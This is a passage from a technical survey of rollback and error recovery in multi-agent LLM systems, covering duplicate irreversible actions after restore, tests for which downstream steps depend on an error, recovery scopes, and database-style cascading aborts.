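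In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, rollback left an unrecorded outside effect in only 2.3% of executions, but few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. So they built 96 workflows that did, with payments, messages and changes to online resources. In each, they caused a failure between the outside action and the checkpoint save, then let the system recover. When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, recovery failed in 90 of the 96 workflows, because an agent with no record of its action tends to repeat it. When the agent saved first, recovery failed in 93, because the checkpoint recorded an action that never happened.

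A crash is dangerous during the short gap between an agent taking an action and saving its progress. An error found late makes this period much longer, because the operator deliberately returns to a checkpoint from before the error. The restored context lacks every outside action taken since that checkpoint, even if the agent saved its progress promptly.

To prevent duplicates, Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent's checkpoint. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If a call is equivalent to an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded result and the action doesn't run again. If it differs in substance, such as in the amount or recipient, the system blocks it, shows the agent the earlier call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch. They have not built this system, and the model could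 misjudge a call.

The system would block a corrected order for 12 packs because it would differ in substance from the logged order for 120. B would then learn that it had already paid, which its restored context does not show, but it would still have to decide what to do about the first payment.

### Recording which calls are the same action

Deciding whether two calls are equivalent is harder than comparing their text. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes a payment to one supplier. The agent then restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier and merges that branch back into the current work.

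The runtime is the trusted software that carries out the agent's calls. If it checks only the restored workspace, it may request the same approval from the school again. It may also let the agent continue with the second supplier after authorizing payment to the first. The runtime therefore needs a record that the restore doesn't change and the agent can't edit.

In that record, a function *q* assigns each call *x* to a real-world action *d*, so that *q*(*x*) = *d*. The runtime also keeps the set *D* of actions it has already authorized, and sorts each call as follows:

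- If *q*(*x*) ∉ *D*, the call is new. The runtime checks it against the purchasing policy and, if it authorizes the action, adds it to *D*.
- If *q*(*x*) ∈ *D*, the call reuses the existing authorization and its recorded result.

After the restore, the copied approval call refers to the same action as the original, so the school isn't asked twice. The two payment calls refer to different actions because the money goes to different suppliers. The shipping calls for the two suppliers refer to the same action because the school should receive one order, whichever supplier sends it. A tool's name and the text of a call are not enough to distinguish these cases.

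Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that the runtime needs a record of which calls refer to which actions. Without it, two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorizations yet require opposite decisions about a restore. To decide exactly, the runtime also needs the results the task still requires, the progress so far and the rules that apply to a call already under way.

The checker uses this record to list every way of finishing the task that the policy allows. It removes any that pass through a point from which some required result that is still possible could no longer finish safely. Each removal can make others necessary, so the checker repeats this step until nothing changes. If none remain, it rejects the operation and returns a proof that no safe version exists.

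For example, suppose a software team must keep both a normal and an emergency release possible. The normal release needs approval before deployment, while the emergency release deploys first and files a report afterwards. Each plan is safe alone. But deploying first rules out the normal release, and forbidding the team to deploy first rules out the emergency release, so the checker rejects the combination.

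Computer-checked proofs in the language Lean cover a finite version of the model in which each result has a fixed order of calls. They show that the checker accepts an operation exactly when a safe way to continue exists. They also cover two forms each of fork (splitting the work into branches), restore and merge, and show that safety holds through any finite sequence of later calls. The extension to calls without a fixed order has only a written proof, as do the theorem that the runtime must record which calls refer to the same action and the result that the full runtime behaves like an idealized one.

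The proofs also assume that the runtime sees every tool call and correctly assigns each call to an action. In the running example, the assignment is the hard part. If the runtime treats B's corrected payment for 12 packs as the same action as the payment for 120, it returns the old result and the company keeps an order for 120. If it treats them as different actions and the policy allows both, the company has ordered 132. The checker can stop a restored agent from breaking the purchasing rules, but it never removes authorizations from its log, so an approval based on a wrong figure still counts.

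### Keeping a lesson from the abandoned attempt

A restored agent with exactly its old context may well make the same mistake again, so some recovery systems let it keep a note about the failed attempt. AgentRewind restores the context and the workspace files, then adds the agent's own summary of what went wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, keep a similar memory outside the checkpoints. They describe a rollback from step *t* to an earlier step *r* as

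(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *M*) → (*s*ᵣ, *h*ᵣ, *M*⁺)

where *s* is the state of the environment, *h* is the agent's history and *M* is its memory. The environment and the history go back to step *r*, while the updated memory *M*⁺ contains lessons from the steps that the rollback discarded.

When Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, removing the notes lowered the success rate from 87.8% to 51.2%. An agent that never rolled back succeeded in 62.2% of tasks, so rolling back without the notes was worse than not rolling back at all. Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated science experiments. Success was 76.75% with both rollback and lessons, 69.37% with rollback alone and 70.48% with lessons alone.

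This is not a full rollback in the classical sense, though. Under the standard Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a restored state must be one that a correct run could have produced. If R returns to 10:09 with a note about its mistake at 10:11, its context contains information from an attempt that is absent from the restored record. Strictly speaking, the note is an orphan message from R's abandoned run to its restored one.

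Whether that does harm depends on the note. "The supplier sells packs of 100" is true whatever R did, but "P has my answer", which was true at 10:12, is false once P has rolled back too. Yu and colleagues guard against such stale claims by leaving the agent's current state out of the memory. The memory may contain the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. The agent must treat an observation that depended on a discarded action only as historical evidence and check it again.

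Their rule suits an environment that is rolled back along with the agent. Rolling back B does not reverse a payment, so "B has paid for 120 packs" is still true afterward, and it is probably the most important thing for B to remember. For outside actions, keeping information from the abandoned attempt is safer than forgetting all of it, as B would after a classical restore.

Both groups tested single agents, so neither faced lessons drawn from another agent's messages. Suppose P wrongly tells R that a supplier has closed, and R records this as fact. If both agents then roll back to before that message, the error is gone from P but remains in R's memory, and the restored message record doesn't show that it came from P.

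## Which downstream work has to be discarded

Replaying each agent's log up to the error avoids most of the needless loss caused by returning to the classical recovery line, but someone has to decide which later steps depended on the error. "Depended on" can mean several things, and the definition chosen greatly affects how much work the agents lose.

### Three tests of dependence

The simplest test discards every step that came after the error, which requires only timestamps. Bonagiri and colleagues use it in their repair experiments. They model a run as a chain in which each step depends on all earlier ones, so changing step *i* means rerunning every later step. This is reasonable for a single agent, because the model reads its earlier steps before it writes the next one, but it discards too much when agents have separate contexts. For example, N could have answered another customer's question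 after 10:11 without receiving anything that came from R's mistake.

A narrower test is whether the step had the message in its context, either directly or through something another agent wrote after reading it. Software can check this from a log of what each agent read. Security researchers use the same rule to track untrusted text. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), each model output inherits the security labels of everything the model was given. This catches every influence that passes through the context, but it can also label outputs that the untrusted text didn't affect. The paper mentions that the labels can be narrowed by finding the messages that influenced a response and generating it again from those alone, so that the new response can't depend on messages the model didn't see.

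The narrowest test is whether the step would have differed without the message. A tester can remove the message and rerun the step with everything else unchanged. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this test to search agents. It restores everything before a search step from the log, deletes one of the ten documents shown to the agent at that step and lets the agent continue with the other nine. It repeats this for every document at every search step.

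Because a single rerun may differ just by chance, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran each question four times without the piece of information they were testing. If *c* is the number of reruns that still gave the answer the information pointed to, then the information was:

- influential, if the original answer agreed with it and *c* ≤ 1
- not influential, if the original answer disagreed with it or *c* ≥ 3
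- unscored, if the original answer agreed with it and *c* = 2

This definition is slightly too narrow for rollback because a wrong message that pushes an agent into a different mistake doesn't count as influential, though an operator would want to know about it.

Running four reruns for every step and message would take a lot of compute, even with simulated payments and emails. Asking the agent whether it used the message would take much less, but Zhou and colleagues found that models often answer this question incorrectly. They gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked each model what its answer relied on. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for random guessing, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also reported relying on 65%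 of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues raised balanced accuracy to 0.85–0.90 by fine-tuning four small open models on the results of their own reruns. The training data included answers supplied by another AI, the kind of information closest to a message between agents. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information.

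If the log is complete, these tests are nested. A step that would have differed without the message must have received it somehow, and a step that received it must have come later. (The log is often incomplete, because agents can also pass errors through files and databases.)

### Four hard cases

In each of the following cases, the step came after the error and had the message in its context, so anyone using only those two tests would discard it.

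| Case | Would the step have differed? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a wrong message and ignores it | No | Keep |
| Another source supports the same conclusion | Usually not | Keep, if the source is independent of the error |
| A wrong message leads to a right action | Yes | Check before discarding |
| The sender replaces a message with a reworded one | No, if the meaning is the same | Keep |

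In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the first two cases. They gave a downstream agent a question and enough evidence to answer it, then tested it with and without a message from an upstream agent. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, the upstream agent was wrong on 92 questions. When the downstream agent was GPT-4o mini, the upstream messages turned 11 right answers into wrong ones and left the other 81 scores unchanged.

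The agent was right both with and without the message on six of the 81 questions, and wrong both times on the other 75. On those 75, the message may have replaced one wrong answer with another, which a pass-or-fail score can't detect, so the unchanged scores don't show that the agent ignored all 81 messages.

A step may have to be discarded even if the agent had good evidence of its own, because agents don't reliably use such evidence. Across five benchmarks and five downstream models, Gong and colleagues identified 2,667 cases in which the agent could answer correctly without the upstream agent's message. Seeing the message made it answer wrongly in 297 of them, or 11.1%, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 reversals they examined, the agent had copied the upstream agent's specific wrong answer. In many of the reasoning traces, the agent cited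 the correct evidence and then adopted the wrong answer. Keeping a step is therefore justified only if the agent's other evidence supports the conclusion it actually reached.

The removal test has a different problem when a conclusion is overdetermined, meaning that more than one message would be enough to produce it. Suppose two researchers copy the same wrong pack size from an old catalogue and both tell P to buy 120 packs. Removing either message leaves P's decision unchanged, so neither appears to matter, but removing both would change it. The tester has to remove all the withdrawn messages together and check that the remaining sources don't depend on the same error.

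A wrong message can also be useful. Gong and colleagues used a stronger upstream model, Kimi K2.6, on questions that required several facts, and found 22 cases in which its wrong answer improved the downstream agent's answer. In 86% of these, the right answer appeared somewhere in the upstream agent's reasoning. The improved answers still depended on a wrong message by any of the three tests. Dependence shows that a step has lost its basis, but someone still has to compare the step with the corrected information to find out whether it was wrong.

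Rewording makes dependence harder to trace. R's "120 packs" may reach B as "ten dozen cartons", which a search for matching text would miss. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks information by its meaning. On a benchmark designed for this task, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and a competing tool, FIDES, scored 0.522 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed links and false alarms. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved content that had changed form or passed from one session to another. Its false alarms mainly came from agents that were discussing the same topic or already had the fact.

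Rewording also occurs when a restored agent resends its message after a rollback. If P tells N that the order "is confirmed for dispatch" instead of "will ship", N has no reason to redo anything. The useful comparison is between the old message and its replacement, and this applies to corrections too. If R's message had never arrived, B would have bought nothing, but if R had sent the right number, B would have paid the same supplier for 12 packs. Substituting the corrected message therefore gives a better idea of which work to keep than deleting the wrong one does.

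### Four scopes of recovery

A recovery system has to turn a test of dependence into a set of steps to discard. Let *e* be the step where the error entered. The main options, from widest to narrowest, are:

- **Full restart:** discard every step.
- **Everything after the earliest conflict:** discard *e* and all the steps that came later, written Later(*e*).
- **Descendants:** discard *e* and every step that a path in the dependency graph connects to it, written Desc(*e*). The dependency graph is a record of which steps used the output of which earlier steps.
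- **Descendants minus supported steps:** discard Desc(*e*) except for the set *S* of steps that have enough support from elsewhere.

Each option discards a subset of what the one above it does:

Desc(*e*) ∖ *S* ⊆ Desc(*e*) ⊆ Later(*e*) ⊆ all steps

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) defines the descendants of a faulty premise *p* as the beliefs that have *p* anywhere in their chain of justifications. Removing them leaves unconnected beliefs alone, but it also removes beliefs supported by both *p* and a sound second source, because *p* is still in their chain.

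Researchers solved a version of this problem long before language models. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes the truth maintenance systems that Doyle introduced in 1979. These systems stored the justifications for each belief and withdrew the belief when its justifications failed. Databases have a similar method called Delete and Rederive, which *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites as a precedent for agents. It deletes everything a change might affect, then restores the entries that the remaining data still support.

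Those systems had explicit rules for what followed from what. As *PACMI* points out, an agent's evidence and conclusions are in ordinary language, so a model has to infer how they relate. The old record also has to stay available, because "120 packs" is still the right answer to a question about what R originally said.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, rolling back to just before the earliest conflict is the cheapest option. Their theorem concerns a single agent whose user changes the request partway through. The agent has completed the steps *τ* = (*ε*₁, …, *ε*ₙ) under the request *S*₀ when a revision *φ* arrives. If it keeps the first *k* steps and discards the rest, the cost is

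Cost(*k*) = C_comp(*τ*ₖ₊₁, …, *τ*ₙ) + C_waste(*τ*ₖ₊₁, …, *τ*ₙ)

where C_comp is the cost of compensating for the discarded actions and C_waste is the cost of the lost work. The assumptions are:

1. The first *k* steps are compatible with the revised request if and only if every compensable or irreversible action among them is still valid.
2. Rolling back further never lowers the cost of compensation.
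3. Rolling back further never lowers the amount of lost work.

Let *i*_bad be the position of the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised request. The theorem states that the best choice is *k* = *i*_bad − 1. By the first assumption, the agent can't keep step *i*_bad, but it can keep any number of steps before it. By the other two, keeping fewer steps is never cheaper, so it should keep as many as it can. (Zhai and colleagues call this the unique minimum, but that requires costs that strictly increase. The assumptions as stated allow ties.)

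One can apply the theorem to an error found late by treating the corrected fact, such as "a pack holds 100 units", as the revision. The proof doesn't depend on the reason for the change, so it still holds wherever the assumptions do.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, comparing seven policies in 144 runs each. The agent used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel or prepare reports for publication, in tasks of 12 to 15 steps. A separate model instance scored the results from 1 to 5, checking the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's account of them.

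| Policy | Quality | Discarded actions per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Add the revision and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

A restart discarded 14.6 times as many actions as the rule did, and the small difference in quality was not statistically significant. The rule used about 17% more tokens, so saving completed actions did not reduce computation.

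The design of the experiment largely determined the 14.6 figure. Each revision arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was only about one action to discard. In a separate test with a script in place of the model, Zhai and colleagues also delivered revisions after all such actions were done. The rule then discarded 2.10 actions and a restart discarded 7.67, a ratio of about 3.7. This second test is closer to what happens when an error is found late.

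The theorem also assumes one linear trace. Sorting several agents' steps by time produces one, but some steps after the conflict may belong to agents that never received the error. The algorithm undoes every reversible action after the rollback point and compensates for every compensable one, including correct actions. If N had sent another customer an accurate email at 10:16, N would have to send that customer a correction.

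Another problem is that the algorithm checks only compensable and irreversible actions for conflicts. Suppose an agent writes "120 packs" into a purchasing plan, which is a reversible change, and makes the payment six steps later. The algorithm skips the file and rolls back only to the payment, which leaves the wrong number in the plan. If the agent had not yet paid, the algorithm would not roll anything back. In the runs where every available action was harmless or reversible, the algorithm's average quality was 3.70, the same as for adding the revision and carrying on, while a restart scored 3.93.

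Zhai and colleagues justify the first assumption by arguing that a model can redo its reasoning from valid context. The agent's earlier context is usually still true after a user revision, but it may contain the error when an error is found late. In the running example, the first conflicting action with an outside effect is B's payment at 10:15. Rolling back to just before that payment would leave "120 packs" in the contexts of R, P and B. The operator could tell B the correct pack size, but B would have to weigh it against P's instruction, and experiments by Gong and colleagues suggest that an agent may follow the instruction. When an error is found late, the search should therefore begin with the original error, here the misreading at 10:11.

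### Recomputing only what read the changed data

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a dependency graph to avoid discarding everything after a conflict. The system is also designed for users who change a request while the work is under way. It handles workflows whose steps form a graph without loops and read structured, versioned data.

REVISE first logs every field that each step reads, such as a plan's budget, through a small wrapper around the shared data. The wrapper distinguishes data a step used as input from data that determined which step would run next. If a step goes through a whole list, the wrapper records that too, so adding or deleting an item counts as a change to something the step read.

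When a revision arrives, REVISE compares the old and new data to find the changed fields. It then looks up the steps that read any of those fields and follows the graph to all their descendants. These steps and their descendants form the impact set. For example, a change to the budget affects the steps that read the budget and those that used their results, but not a parallel step that only looked up flight times.

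The system then assigns actions to the steps according to whether they are affected and how far they have got:

| Step | Affected | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Recompute, if still needed | Reuse the result |
| Running | Cancel | Continue |
| Not yet started | Avoid starting it with the old data | Start as planned |

If the revised workflow still needs a cancelled or avoided step, REVISE recomputes it with the new data. Its named actions are cancel, avoid, recompute, continue and reuse. Starting an unaffected step as planned is normal execution.

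REVISE checks each result again before making it final. This is necessary because a running step may read a changed field after the system has classed the step as unaffected. Each step therefore keeps a list of everything it read, along with the version of the data it started from. The system compares this list with every revision made since that version and holds back the step's outside effects until the check succeeds. A revision and a final check can't run at the same time.

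REVISE discards more work when its records are incomplete. If the records identify only the earliest point of conflict, it recomputes everything after that point. If it can't find a safe point, it starts again. In a test of 12,000 simulated workflows, it recomputed 50.0% of the active work with complete records, 81.7% with half the records and 100% with none.

Qi and colleagues compared REVISE with restarting and with recomputing everything after the earliest conflict, using Qwen3-14B in two existing applications. One was built with LangGraph and the other with LLMCompiler, a framework that runs tool calls in parallel.

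| Application | Calls, full restart | Calls, everything after the conflict | Calls, REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 10.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| LLMCompiler | 6.00 | 5.19 | 3.56 |

REVISE made 40.6–56.0% fewer model calls than a restart and 31.3–43.6% fewer than recomputing everything after the conflict. The recompute method had the same records of what each step read, so REVISE's savings over it came from discarding less work. In the LLMCompiler application, though, token use fell by only 7.9% and 5.8%. Users' waiting time also changed little, because the steps REVISE avoided rerunning would often have run in parallel with slower ones.

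All 15,939 runs in the evaluation, including 15,000 in a test under heavy load, gave the same result as restarting with the latest request. None released an outdated result or outside effect. The tests ran in a single process and did not cover crashes or agents on separate machines.

How much a system like this saves depends on how often the work branches. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users of coding agents had sent while the agent was working. Twenty were real revisions. Some of the work appeared to be on an independent branch in only six of those, and in three others the revision affected the whole workflow or one unbroken chain. They chose the 30 messages for variety, so these counts are not estimates of how often each kind occurs.

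An operator could use REVISE for a late-found error by entering the correction as a revision to the pack size. REVISE is harder to apply to messages between agents, because an agent normally reads a whole message, not one field. If R's message also contained a delivery date, the log would show that P had read both but not which one P used. REVISE also would not have stopped B's payment, because the final check holds back an effect only if the revision arrives before the check, and at 10:15 nobody knew of the error.

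### Sparing steps that have other support

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied errors that had already spread, which is closer to the problem of late discovery. Such work is rare. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agent memory. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. It also found no account of how rollback should work across several agents.

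Dependency-guided repair, a method by Wang, Yu and colleagues, also applies to a single agent. It assumes that someone has already identified the faulty memories. The agent has to log the memories and earlier steps that each step used. The method builds a graph from this log and follows the graph forward from each fault. It records the order of steps but doesn't use that order to trace how an error spreads, because a later step may have nothing to do with the error.

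The result is a set of candidates, *A*₀. The method then removes the candidates with independent support. A claim, plan or answer counts as supported if it cites at least one source that is neither faulty nor in *A*₀. The user's request doesn't count, since it prompts a step without confirming it. Steps in *A*₀ can't support one another either, which prevents two wrong conclusions from vouching for each other. If *P* is the set of steps that pass, the steps to invalidate are

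*A* = *A*₀ ∖ *P*

The system deletes the faulty memories and invalidates the steps in *A*, but it reruns only those that could affect the final answer, along with whatever those steps need. It also reruns the step that produced a faulty memory, even if that step's own sources were sound, to produce a corrected replacement.

In one test case, a support agent correctly noted a 30-day refund window, then changed it to 45 days while updating a summary. The system followed the graph from the bad summary to 21 memories and steps. It kept four of the memories because they had support from elsewhere. It then regenerated the summary and the later answer, which now gave the window as 30 days.

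Wang, Yu and colleagues ran 150 such cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o and planted faults. Dependency-guided repair produced a correct final answer in 85.3% of cases, with an average of 5.70 model calls. The best competing method, in which a language model read the failed run and chose what to repair, succeeded in 77.3% and averaged 9.80 calls. On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0%, and the next best method recovered 54.0%.

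A correct answer didn't always mean the memory was sound. When the experimenters loaded the repaired memory into a fresh GPT-4o agent and repeated the last request, 26.6% of the cases recovered by dependency-guided repair failed again, compared with 12.1% for the competing method. Rerunning almost every step lowered the recurrence rate to 7.1% but took 24 calls per case. With two other models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, dependency-guided repair had a lower recurrence rate than the competing method, so its disadvantage may be specific to GPT-4o. Each result comes from a single run.

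Removing the support check raised recovery from 85.3% to 88.0% but required 14% more model calls. One likely reason for the higher recovery is that the check is lenient. A plan that sets both a destination and a budget passes if it cites one good source for the destination, even if the budget came from a faulty memory. The recovery measure also favors discarding too much, because an agent that redoes a correct step will usually get it right again.

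*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which uses a stricter check. For each possible link, it asks a model whether a conclusion would still hold if its premise were no longer valid. The link is strict if the conclusion would fail, and weak if the premise contributes but the conclusion would still hold without it. StateGraph discards a conclusion only when a strict link fails and no independent source is enough to establish it. When a weak link fails and there is no other support, it marks the conclusion as uncertain, which suits conclusions that someone should check before discarding.

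On 50 constructed cases, StateGraph's rate of needless invalidation was 5.2%. The rate rose to 21.0% without the support check and to 25.0% when the system discarded every conclusion it reached in the graph. Removing the support check also lowered the F1 score for finding the affected conclusions from 79.5 to 68.2. This score counts needless discards as errors, which can go unnoticed when the final answer is correct.

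Chains of conclusions made the task harder for all the systems. StateGraph's F1 score was 82.7 for conclusions one link from the change and 75.1 for those at least three links away. The score of the strongest competing memory system without StateGraph's propagation method fell from 75.8 to 49.1. The samples were small, with 10 to 15 cases each, and none involved several agents.

StateGraph infers links from conversation histories, but its search for possible links found only 62.5% of the real ones, so many dependencies never reached the later checks. Logging what agents read can avoid much of this problem. Where the records are doubtful, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* suggests combining the planned dependencies with the reads that software observed, and checking a wider area. A missing link is more dangerous than an extra one because it leaves the error in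 use.

### The scopes applied to the running example

A full restart discards everything from 10:02 on, including the accurate 10:06 email. The narrower scopes all start from R's misreading at 10:11 and discard the same four steps: the misreading, R's 10:12 message, P's instruction and B's payment. Selective recovery therefore keeps the email. Discarding the payment only means that the agents stop treating it as valid.

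The narrower scopes agree because every step after 10:11 resulted from the error. Suppose the agents had taken two more steps before the operator found the error. At 10:18, N answered another customer's question about opening hours. At 10:20, P reserved a delivery slot at the warehouse. P had R's "120 packs" in its context, but the true stock data from 10:02 already showed that a delivery was needed, and one slot is enough for either quantity.

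| Scope | Email, 10:06 | Payment, 10:15 | N's reply, 10:18 | P's delivery slot, 10:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | Discard | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Everything after the misreading | Keep | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Descendants | Keep | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| Descendants minus supported steps | Keep | Discard | Keep | Keep |

To keep the delivery slot, the software has to rebuild P's context without the wrong message and include the reservation as an established fact. Cutting the context back to 10:12 would delete the reservation too. Dependency-guided repair treats the steps it preserves in a similar way.

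The support check has to cover each part of P's instruction separately. The instruction to buy 120 packs also drew on the true stock data, which showed that the company needed more units. That data supports placing an order but not the number of packs. If one good source were enough to keep the whole instruction, a restored B might read it and buy 120 packs again.

### How delay widens the affected set

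In the running example, the last 15 minutes of the detection delay added no steps to discard, because the agents had stopped exchanging messages. In a busier system, the affected set would have kept growing.

A simple model illustrates how fast this can happen. Suppose each agent that receives an error passes it to two new agents five minutes later, and no agent receives it twice. After 20 minutes, the number of agents reached, including the first, is

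1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

After 40 minutes it is 511. These are the agents that had the error in their context, directly or through another agent's output.

Now suppose each message has an independent 50% chance of making a difference to what its receiver does, and that an unaffected receiver passes on nothing wrong. Each affected agent then affects one other on average, so the expected number after 20 minutes is

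1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5

After 40 minutes it is only nine. In general, if each agent sends *b* messages per round and a fraction *p* of them matter, the expected number of affected agents after *g* rounds is

1 + *bp* + (*bp*)² + … + (*bp*)ᵍ

The product *bp* determines how the expected number of affected agents grows with delay. The number levels off if *bp* is below 1, grows by one agent per round if it is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. If 75% of the messages matter instead of half, the expected number is about 13 after 20 minutes and 75 after 40.

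These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Real agents often message the same few others, so the error would run out of new agents to reach. Messages that repeat the same claim are also not independent. Outcomes vary widely around the averages. With *p* at one half, there is a 25% chance that neither of the first two messages matters and the error goes no further.

Measurements of real failures show how far a fault travels better than how widely it spreads. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a median of five recorded links separated the original fault from the visible failure, with a range of two to eight. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

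An operator who traces the error outward also doesn't have to check every agent that received it. In the model with *p* at one half, the operator checks the first agent's two recipients, then the recipients of whichever ones were affected, and so on. After 20 minutes, this takes an average of eight checks, instead of the 30 needed to check every recipient. The operator must know who received each message and be able to tell, at each stage, whether it affected the recipient.

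## Dependence through shared files, databases and memory

Tracing an error from one recipient to the next works only if agents pass it on in messages. They can also pass it on through shared state, meaning the files, databases, memory stores and live systems that several of them read and write. Suppose that at 10:11 R also enters its wrong pack size in the company's product table, and at 10:20 N uses the table to tell another customer how many units a pack contains. N's answer is wrong because of R's mistake, but the message graph shows no path from that mistake to N because R never sent N a message.

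The graph can cover this case if a write and a later read count as a message. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987) do the reverse in *The Problem*, the first chapter of their database textbook. They let transactions exchange messages only by storing them in the database, so sending is a write and receiving is a read. Shared state is still harder to trace than messages, because a table entry has no list of recipients and any agent may read it later without the writer knowing.

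### Cascading aborts

A database transaction is a run of a program that should take effect completely or not at all. It ends either with a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or with an abort, after which the database removes them. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two items, *x* and *y*, both start with the value 1:

1. Transaction *T*₁ writes 2 to *x*.
2. Transaction *T*₂ reads *x* and gets 2.
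3. *T*₂ writes 3 to *y*.

If *T*₁ now aborts, the database restores *x* to 1. *T*₂ used the value that was undone, so it must abort too, and *y* goes back to 1. This is a cascading abort, and it would spread to any transaction that had read *y*.

The database can do this only while *T*₂ is still running. If *T*₂ committed after step 3, the database would have to either keep a result computed from a withdrawn value or abort *T*₂ and break the guarantee that a commit is permanent.

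Databases therefore restrict the order of reads and commits. An execution is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed. It avoids cascading aborts if transactions read only values whose writers have already committed.

| Order of events | Recoverable | Avoids cascading aborts |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ writes *x*, *T*₂ reads *x*, *T*₂ commits, *T*₁ commits | No | No |
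| *T*₁ writes *x*, *T*₂ reads *x*, *T*₁ commits, *T*₂ commits | Yes | No |
| *T*₁ writes *x*, *T*₁ commits, *T*₂ reads *x*, *T*₂ commits | Yes | Yes |

*T*₂ only has to delay its commit until *T*₁ has committed for the execution to be recoverable. Avoiding cascading aborts requires *T*₂ to delay its read until *T*₁ has committed or aborted, so that *T*₁ can abort without affecting other transactions.

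Both conditions assume that a transaction's faults are found before it commits. R's entry in the product table would normally commit at once, and N reads it nine minutes later. That execution is recoverable and avoids cascading aborts, but N's answer is still wrong. The database could have protected N only by keeping R's entry uncommitted until someone found the error, 19 minutes later.

Bernstein and colleagues also describe a dependence that the database doesn't record. A user reads the output of *T*₁ on a screen and, because of it, types something into *T*₂. If *T*₁ then aborts, *T*₂ should abort as well, but the database has no record that the user's input depended on *T*₁. An agent can create the same kind of dependence, because what it reads from one system enters its context and may affect its request to another. The product database can log the read and the payment service can log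 the payment, but neither log connects the two.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, carries cascading aborts over to agents. A run contains what Khan calls a causal cascade if there are two operations *j* and *p* such that

¬aborted(*j*) ∧ *p* ∈ preds(*j*) ∧ aborted(*p*)

where preds(*j*) is the set of earlier operations whose writes *j* saw, directly or through others. In words, *j* survives although something it drew on has gone.

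Khan tested this in 600 sessions with three models. A planner wrote a plan, an executor read it and produced a result, and a supervisor could then retract the plan. The supervisors retracted 120 plans. Without cascading aborts, the executor's result remained in all 120 cases, while cascading aborts removed it every time. This follows from the design, because the executor always read the plan. The retraction rate was less predictable. It was zero with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2. Cascading aborts discarded the executor's result whether or not the plan's fault had affected it.

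### Why the usual remedies cost agents more

Databases usually keep transactions from interfering with each other through locking or optimistic control. With locking, a transaction reserves the items it reads or writes, and any other transaction that needs conflicting access must wait. With optimistic control, transactions run without waiting for each other, but a transaction must abort and start again if the data it read is out of date when it tries to commit.

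*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both methods suit programs that finish in milliseconds. An agent may spend minutes on inference between a read and a write, and some agents run for hours. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole code repository, so they lock a lot of data and are likely to find that some of it has changed. Restarting an agent throws away everything the model has worked out.

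Optimistic concurrency control holds a transaction's writes in a private buffer until the transaction commits, but an agent debugging a running service has to apply each change to see what it does. If the agent later has to abort, its changes have already taken effect, and the service may offer no general way to reverse them.

Lyu and colleagues tested locking, optimistic control and no coordination on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials per pair and method. With locking, agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for something the other had locked, and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents run one after the other. Optimistic control caused 0.95 aborts per trial, ran slightly slower than one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination were about 1.5 times as fast as agents run one at a time, but only 13% of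 their trials ended in a correct state.

Khan found lower costs. Locking raised the price of one of three workloads by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made little difference to the other two. In a separate test of an optimistic method, with GPT-4o mini, the extra token use was roughly

108% × the share of attempts that aborted

or about one repeated model output per abort. The two sets of results are compatible, because an abort in Khan's test discarded a single output, while in the tests by Lyu and colleagues it discarded an agent's whole task up to that point. The cost of a cascading abort therefore depends heavily on how much an agent does between commits.

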